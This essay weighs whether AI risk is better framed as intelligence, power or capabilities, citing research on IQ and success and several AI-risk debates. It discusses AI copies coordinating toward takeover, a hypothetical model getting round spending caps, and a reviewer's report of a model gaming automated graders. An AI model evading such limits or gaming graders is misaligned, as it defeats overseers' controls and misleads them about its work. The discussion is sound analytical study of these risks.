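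Intelligence and power can each increase without the other. If two neighbours each dig a well, both can do more than before, but neither gains control over the other. If one then secretly fills in the other's well, he gains no water, but his neighbour now has to ask him for it.

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) presents a simple formal model of "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. It argues that the usual idea of AGI is poorly suited to identifying the most dangerous systems because it ignores how other agents affect what a system can do and which strategies it adopts.

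For example, an AI that negotiates prices for a supermarket might get excellent terms from farmers who negotiate for themselves. If the farmers start using an equally good AI, the supermarket's AI will have less influence, although its ability hasn't changed. It would still get the same score on a test it takes alone.

Averaging over a class of environments also removes some of the luck of being in a particular position, so power-intelligence is closer to an ability than Stalin's power was. But it still depends on which environments the evaluator includes. A system's power-intelligence might be high among farmers and very low among professional traders.

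*Defining dangerous AI* also distinguishes between relationships of competition, dependence and complementarity. It counts an AI as dangerous if the AI combines high power-intelligence with relationships that could give it a reason to harm others. A system that needs people to run its power stations depends on them, so it has a reason to keep them alive. If it competes with them for electricity, it may have a reason to get rid of them. These relationships can change without any change in the system's intelligence or final goal, for instance if engineers build power stations that run themselves.

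### What a high score buys

IQ tests let us check how closely ability correlates with worldly success among people. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined studies that followed people over time. After correction for measurement error, intelligence correlated at 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. Strenze called intelligence a powerful predictor of success, but not an overwhelmingly better one than school grades or parents' social position.

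*Smart and rich?*, a textbook figure based on a 2007 study by Jay Zagorsky, shows a somewhat higher correlation with income, 0.30, among 7,403 Americans whom researchers followed for 25 years.

A correlation of 0.20 leaves a lot of room for other causes. If ability and income both follow bell curves on a suitable scale, someone with an IQ of 115 has about a 58 per cent chance of earning more than the typical person. Someone with an IQ of 145 has about a 4 per cent chance of being among the top 1 per cent of earners, roughly four times the chance of someone with an average IQ. Bergman (2014) lists other influences on a career, including personality, the aspirations of children and their parents, and the opportunities a society offers.

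Income is also an imperfect measure of power. A surgeon may earn more than the minister who decides whether to close her hospital. Swedish records allow a better test, because researchers can look up the army test scores of men who later reached high office.

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used these records for more than a million men. The typical chief executive of a large company had a cognitive ability score equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and 17 per cent of the men had scored at least as well. Military psychologists had also rated the recruits on non-cognitive traits such as persistence and social maturity, and future chief executives stood out at least as much on these.

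*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish local politicians and members of parliament had also scored higher on average than the population they represented. The difference remained when the researchers took family background into account, so it doesn't simply reflect the advantages of being born into a successful family.

Cognitive ability seems to matter less among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Something other than ability, perhaps luck, connections or a greater desire for money, must have decided which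 well-paid men became extremely well paid.

### Intelligence compared with height

Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. The Swedish data on chief executives count against this, at least in business. Men who went on to run large companies were taller than average, but they were further above average in ability than in height.

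This doesn't fully refute Patel, because he was thinking of people like Trump and Xi Jinping, who have far more power than a Swedish chief executive. There are too few national leaders for a reliable comparison, and hardly any have published their scores on a proper intelligence test.

He is right that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but this would be true even if intelligence and power were fairly strongly correlated. Suppose ability and power both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5 among a million people. The most powerful person would be nearly five standard deviations above average in power, but their expected ability would be only about half as far above average. That is an IQ of about 136, which around 7,500 of the million people would exceed. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect the most powerful person to be the tallest, even if height correlated with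 power.

Many able people also never try to become powerful. Patel says that physicists are not running the world, but most physicists would rather do physics. Their absence from government is weak evidence about how well they would do if they wanted power.

### Individuals and groups

A person's abilities can greatly benefit a group even if they bring that person little. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and, by Patel's account, died in poverty and lies in an unmarked pauper's grave. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire. Hobbes similarly called mathematics the true mother of fortifications and engines of war, although the public credited the craftsmen who built them.

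Patel cites the economist Garett Jones's claim that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with prosperity among nations. He attributes the difference to spillovers, meaning that intelligent people benefit those around them by saving and cooperating more, and by working together on things like semiconductors.

The stronger correlation does not establish this, because averaging removes individual luck. Suppose there are no spillovers, and each person's income correlates at 0.20 with their own ability and otherwise depends on independent luck. Take many countries of 10,000 people whose average IQs differ with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The correlation between average ability and average income would be about 0.99, but a country 4.5 points ahead would be richer by only 0.06 standard deviations of individual income. To find spillovers, we would have to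 show that raising everybody's ability increases incomes by more than the sum of the separate gains.

National comparisons also can't easily separate cause from effect, because rich countries have better schools and healthier children, which can raise test scores. The prisoner's dilemma experiments by Proto and colleagues were far smaller in scale, but they are better evidence for spillovers because the researchers decided who played with whom. Players in the high-scoring groups gained from one another's cooperation.

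Hobbes thought the greatest human power was that of many people united by consent under one person or government. This helps explain why Stalin had more power than any one person's intelligence could account for. He could use the abilities of Soviet engineers, generals and spies without having those abilities himself.

AI may change how such groups form. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of a highly capable AI pursuing shared goals. Human groups have to combine people with different talents, and power tends to go to whoever is best placed to direct them. A single AI might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skills, and its copies might cooperate without a leader having to win their trust.

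This is a serious objection to using Patel's picture of human power to predict what AI could do. However, it assumes that the copies share a goal and keep it while working on different tasks. According to the reply, the number of copies also depends on the available computing power, so a brilliant AI with one small computer would still be short of what Hobbes called instrumental power.

The owners of the computers could become much more powerful instead. *Extreme power concentration* points out that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could delay them. AI agents could take over their work and might be far more loyal. A ruler who had enough of them could stay in power with much less of the consent that Hobbes described, even if neither the ruler nor any single agent was exceptionally intelligent.

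## Whether the power view clarifies or distorts argument about advanced AI

Patel thinks treating intelligence as a kind of power is a mistake. Some of the people who worry most about AI treat intelligence this way on purpose, because they think the word "intelligence" makes people underestimate what a very capable machine could do. Their critics reply that talk of power makes people overestimate intelligence, or fear the wrong things.

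### Why Yudkowsky says "power"

In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky imagines how early humans would have looked to someone who knew only about claws, shells and venom. Humans had no armour, their fingers were too weak to break a tree, and their bodies couldn't get hot enough to melt metal. Such an observer wouldn't have predicted fighter jets or genetic engineering. Yudkowsky then asks why people are so sure that an AI couldn't do anything interesting over the internet unless a programmer built it a robot body.

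Yudkowsky thinks that when people hear "intelligence", they often picture a stereotype of "booksmarts", such as a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. So they object that success also takes charisma, that intelligence is no match for a gun, or that an AI would have no money. He answers that charisma resides in the brain and that people invented both guns and money.

He is right that the stereotype leaves out most of what brains do. But a physicist facing a mugger gains nothing from human minds having invented the gun. The essay shows what many minds have produced over thousands of years, which is different from what one mind can do with the resources it has today.

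Describing intelligence as power also makes it harder to assume that a clever machine will be kind. Writer, an Effective Altruism Forum user who posted an animated version of the essay, connects it to the orthogonality thesis and argues that if an AI could be very powerful without sharing human values, people have reason to worry. Someone who hears that a machine is "superintelligent" may imagine a wise adviser, but few people would infer anything about its aims from hearing that it is "extremely powerful".

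In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi similarly separates intelligence from wisdom. He credits OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He reports that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing whatever an automated grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's opinion of one model, but it wouldn't make sense to a reader who took "intelligent" to include good judgement.

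### Abler people with the same morals

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made a related argument about using drugs, genetic changes and other methods to make people cleverer. Cleverer people would speed up science, and scientific progress tends to reduce the number of people needed to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon. They concluded that raising cognitive ability without improving people's morals would make catastrophe more likely, and that finding ways to improve morals was therefore urgent.

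The argument doesn't require intelligence to corrupt anybody. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly virus in any given year if they knew how to make it. If 100,000 people know how, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 1 per cent a year. If ten million people know how, the chance is about 63 per cent.

This calculation leaves out defence. Cleverer people could also develop vaccines faster and detect an attack sooner, so the conclusion depends on whether greater ability helps attackers more than defenders. That probably varies by weapon, though defenders always have the disadvantage of needing to succeed nearly every time.

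Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence is good even for the species that has it. He judges a biological strategy by how long its lineage lasts. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, whereas horseshoe crabs have lasted some 450 million years. In mass extinctions, small bodies and broad diets helped animals survive, but Klotz finds no sign that intelligence did. He also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they reproduce more slowly. Humans invented nuclear weapons within about 10,000 years of starting to farm, and he thinks no other survival strategy has produced comparable threats to the species that uses it. He concludes that even an artificial general intelligence with good aims would inherit this danger.

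The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair. They are a group of species, many of them extinct, so the human counterpart would be the primates or the mammals rather than one young species. Klotz also chooses some of the longest survivors in the history of life, and he acknowledges that countless unintelligent lineages died out. The only species with general intelligence available for comparison is still alive. Klotz also grants that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid.

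Klotz's better point is that people's ability to change the world has grown faster than their ability to predict the results. But prediction is part of intelligence, so it isn't obvious that more intelligence would make this problem worse. An AI that foresaw side effects much better than people do might be less likely to destroy itself by accident. The danger would be greatest for a society that gained new powers without the foresight to match, which is close to Persson and Savulescu's fear that morals would not keep up with power.

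### Brains or tools?

One of Klotz's examples also complicates the idea of power. Cyanobacteria, which have no intelligence, put oxygen into the Earth's atmosphere and so made animal life possible. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, and by that definition bacteria have had a great deal of it. But they couldn't have chosen to use it differently, so they had no power in the sense of an agent's ability to bring about what it wants.

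Narayanan and Kapoor introduce their definition to argue that intelligence is the wrong thing to study. In a passage Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded thinking about advanced AI, and they propose replacing them with capability and power. They think technology is the source of humanity's power, and they expect people and organisations to keep control of AI as they did of electricity. Yudkowsky also wants to talk about power, because he thinks it follows from intelligence, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think much of it doesn't.

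History offers Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Klotz puts the human population at perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago and more than eight billion now. Human brains have not grown in that time, so the increase must come mostly from what people accumulated, such as crops, tools, writing and laws. Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, calls the brain "quite a modest" part of the explanation for human dominance. He points out that people gained an advantage over lions mainly by developing tools that let them keep their distance.

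Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual case for AI catastrophe in three parts: superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, those goals will probably be bad, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. One reason people give for the last part is that AI systems would gain power and resources by being far more intelligent than humans. Grace doubts that human history supports this. Humans are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries, so a Stone Age genius had a much harder life than an average American has today.

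*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the website LessWrong, argues that technology came from intelligence. It concedes Patel's point that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but notes that they hire the physicists. In its view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, since people also need goals and courage. It adds that developers will give AI systems goals, and that a computer doesn't need courage.

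Both accounts of history can be true. Lions had as much time as humans but accumulated no tools or knowledge, while the Stone Age genius had the brain but not the accumulated tools and knowledge. The lesson for AI depends on which of the two it resembles more. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tool use and intelligence*, one participant says that a smarter-than-human AI's chance of dominance depends on whether it can tap into humanity's tools and knowledge. An AI could plausibly use anything on Wikipedia, but less plausibly know-how that nobody has written down or tools that require a body. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with far more than the Stone Age genius had, and the history of human technology is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

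### Is a person with an AI always cleverer than the AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that this is roughly true by construction, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. Similarly, a taxi driver and a passenger together are never worse at driving than the driver alone, as long as the passenger doesn't interfere. That doesn't show whether the passenger could take over in an emergency or would notice a wrong turn.

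Chess is the reply's main example. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted chess played by teams of a person and a computer, and argued for years that such teams beat the strongest computers. By the reply's account, the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine at chess, but attribute this to speed. They think many other fields are too random for anyone to do much better than people already do. The reply gives two counterexamples in which speed wasn't the obstacle. AI systems have produced new mathematical proofs, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins with about 90 per cent accuracy, where human methods had stalled at around 40 per cent.

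These examples show that human performance isn't always near the limit, but they don't show where the limit lies in war, business or politics. A protein has a definite shape that researchers can check, but nobody can replay an election to see whether a different speech would have won it.

The two sides also disagree about whether intelligence comes in amounts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it isn't well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that its readers are plainly smarter than a mouse, however many dimensions intelligence has. That comparison works when one mind is better at nearly everything, but it doesn't help with Ana and Ben, whose ranking changed with the weights, or with a model that solves extremely hard problems and misreads a simple request. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that predictions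 of an "intelligence explosion" also rely on a single ranking, because intelligence can't grow exponentially without one. However, just as a forger only has to be good at forgery to do harm, an AI doesn't need to be ahead on every dimension to be dangerous.

Control by people could also become a formality. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as accepting that AI might make most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. The executive could still have the legal authority to overrule the AI but no longer know when he should. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think policy has already fallen behind on this issue. They argue that some advanced AI systems are no longer only instruments, and that comparing AI to products, platforms or infrastructure hides the change. On that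 view, comparing AI to electricity hides it too, because electricity does not advise people on how much of it to buy.

### A fear with a bad history

Cave objects to the power view for a different reason. He argues that people understandably expect intelligent machines to enslave them, because Aristotle's idea of natural masters and slaves is in the background of Western culture. This expectation appears in stories from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", to the *Terminator* films. Cave also quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who wrote in 2016 that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men. He says such men have the most to lose because a claim to superior intelligence has long justified their position. If a machine is more intelligent than they are, they must either step aside for it or give up the belief that superior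 intelligence justifies power.

Arguing that the fear of intelligent machines is unfounded because it comes from Western culture would commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever anybody makes toast, its noise is little evidence of a fire, but the kitchen may still be burning, and someone has to look. Likewise, if Western culture would make people afraid of intelligent machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, we learn little from the number of people who are afraid. We would still have to assess the reasons they give, none of which depends on Aristotle, such as the argument that an agent will usually protect its goals.

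Cave doesn't quite commit the fallacy himself. He says the history makes the fear "easier to understand", but he doesn't say it makes the fear false. He also suggests that people outside the elite may worry less, since supposedly superior beings already oppress them. A survey could test this, but he doesn't cite one, so it is hard to tell how much of the fear his account explains.

The history does show people confusing superior understanding with a right to rule, a confusion Jefferson rejected in the case of Newton. "Superintelligent" invites the same confusion because it is praise, and people may come to feel that a superintelligent machine *ought* to make their decisions. "Powerful" carries much less of this suggestion, because people don't think that being able to take something gives anyone a right to it. On this point, talking about power helps with the problem Cave identified.

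Cave's criticism of people's hopes for AI is harder to answer. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave points out that even Galton thought achievement also took zeal and hard work. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, who spoke of solving intelligence and using it to solve everything else, including climate change. Cave worries that such promises weaken people's motivation to consume less. A very intelligent machine might design a cheaper battery, but it couldn't make a government tax coal unless somebody gave it power over the government, and the optimists presumably aren't proposing that.

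### Speaking of capabilities

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna advised people who discuss catastrophic risks to speak of "capabilities" or "competence" instead of intelligence. People disagree about what intelligence is, associate it with consciousness, or dismiss the risks because it is poorly defined. The risks come from systems that can plan far ahead, do scientific research, or manipulate and deceive people, whether or not those systems are conscious or meet a definition of intelligence. A listener who denies that a machine can be "really" intelligent may still accept that it can do these things.

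Describing AI in terms of "capabilities" makes claims easier to test, because researchers can measure whether a model deceives people in a given setting. But a list of capabilities can suggest that each one is optional, and a sensible listener may ask why developers don't leave out deception. Krakovna expects such abilities to develop together, since much of what a system must learn about people to help them is also useful for misleading them. The word "intelligence" conveys that connection better than "capabilities" does.

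An AI system may also have an ability without using it at every opportunity. Grace describes systems that make strategic plans to increase a supermarket chain's profits but never try to manipulate everybody's brains, because their developers didn't design them to behave that way. She thinks economic pressure may favour such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If she is right, even a precise list of what a system can do would overstate how much power it will try to get.

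### The same model with a bank account

Suppose a water company uses a model to answer its employees' questions about contracts. The model can give bad advice, but an employee reads each answer and decides what to do. The following week, without retraining the model, the company gives it an email account, £50,000 to spend on supplies and permission to run programs on the company's computers.

| Word | What has changed | Safeguard it suggests first | What it may miss |
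|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Nothing, since the model is the same | Test the model, or limit how able it is, before release | Careless permissions |
| Power | Nearly everything the model can bring about | Spending limits, human approval, a way to cut off access | A cleverer model that gets round the limits |
| Capabilities | Skills such as negotiating now have real effects | Test each skill and set permissions to match | Skills nobody thought to test |

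The power vocabulary gives the most useful warning here. Suppose the model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and each incident costs the company £50,000, the most the model's permissions allow. At 1,000 tasks a month, the expected loss is £5,000 a month. If the company caps the loss from each incident at £500, the expected loss falls to £50 a month, with no change in the model's intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards of this kind, including audits, fail-safes and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task.

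Suppose the developer replaces the model with a more able one that attempts harm just as rarely but gets round the cap half the time. The expected loss rises from £50 to about £2,500, although the company has changed none of the permissions. The protection a limit gives therefore depends on the skill of the system it restricts, and someone who checked only the permissions would miss the increased risk.

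The distinction between what a system can do and what people have allowed it to do is least reliable for hacking, because hacking is partly the skill of gaining access. The water company's permissions are written in software, and a model that is good at finding software flaws may find some there. Even so, this skill gives a model much less power when its safeguards are on and the company's security staff are alert.

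People can also take away access to a model without making it less capable. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and the company disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Anthropic could do this because customers reached the models through the company. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

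In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject the rule that a more capable AI is a more dangerous one. For an AI that causes a catastrophe on its own, they also consider its autonomy, strategic competence, access to the outside world and ability to keep operating, as well as how weak the safeguards are. They stress that this list isn't universal, since people can do severe harm with a system that has very little autonomy. If a dishonest manager at the water company used the original question-answering model to plan a fraud, the manager would supply the accounts, the money and the intention.

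### Different words, similar safeguards

People who disagree about intelligence may still want many of the same rules. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, describes superintelligent AI arriving within a few years, roughly the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the two sides later wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* together. In it, Kapoor et al. (2025) accept that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI systems the right aims, so safety can't rest on training alone. They call for independent audits and openness from developers, and they want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring, a safeguard that makes sense only if rising capability can itself be dangerous.

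The two sides still disagree about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and think organisations and institutions limit how fast such technologies spread. They say the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do. A water company might well be that slow to let AI run its pumps, but an intruder could use AI against the company without waiting for it to adopt the technology.

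Narayanan and Kapoor's overall approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand for a week is better protected against an AI with bad aims, a criminal using an AI with no bad aims of its own, and an ordinary software fault. Its engineers can start training to do this without first agreeing on what intelligence is.
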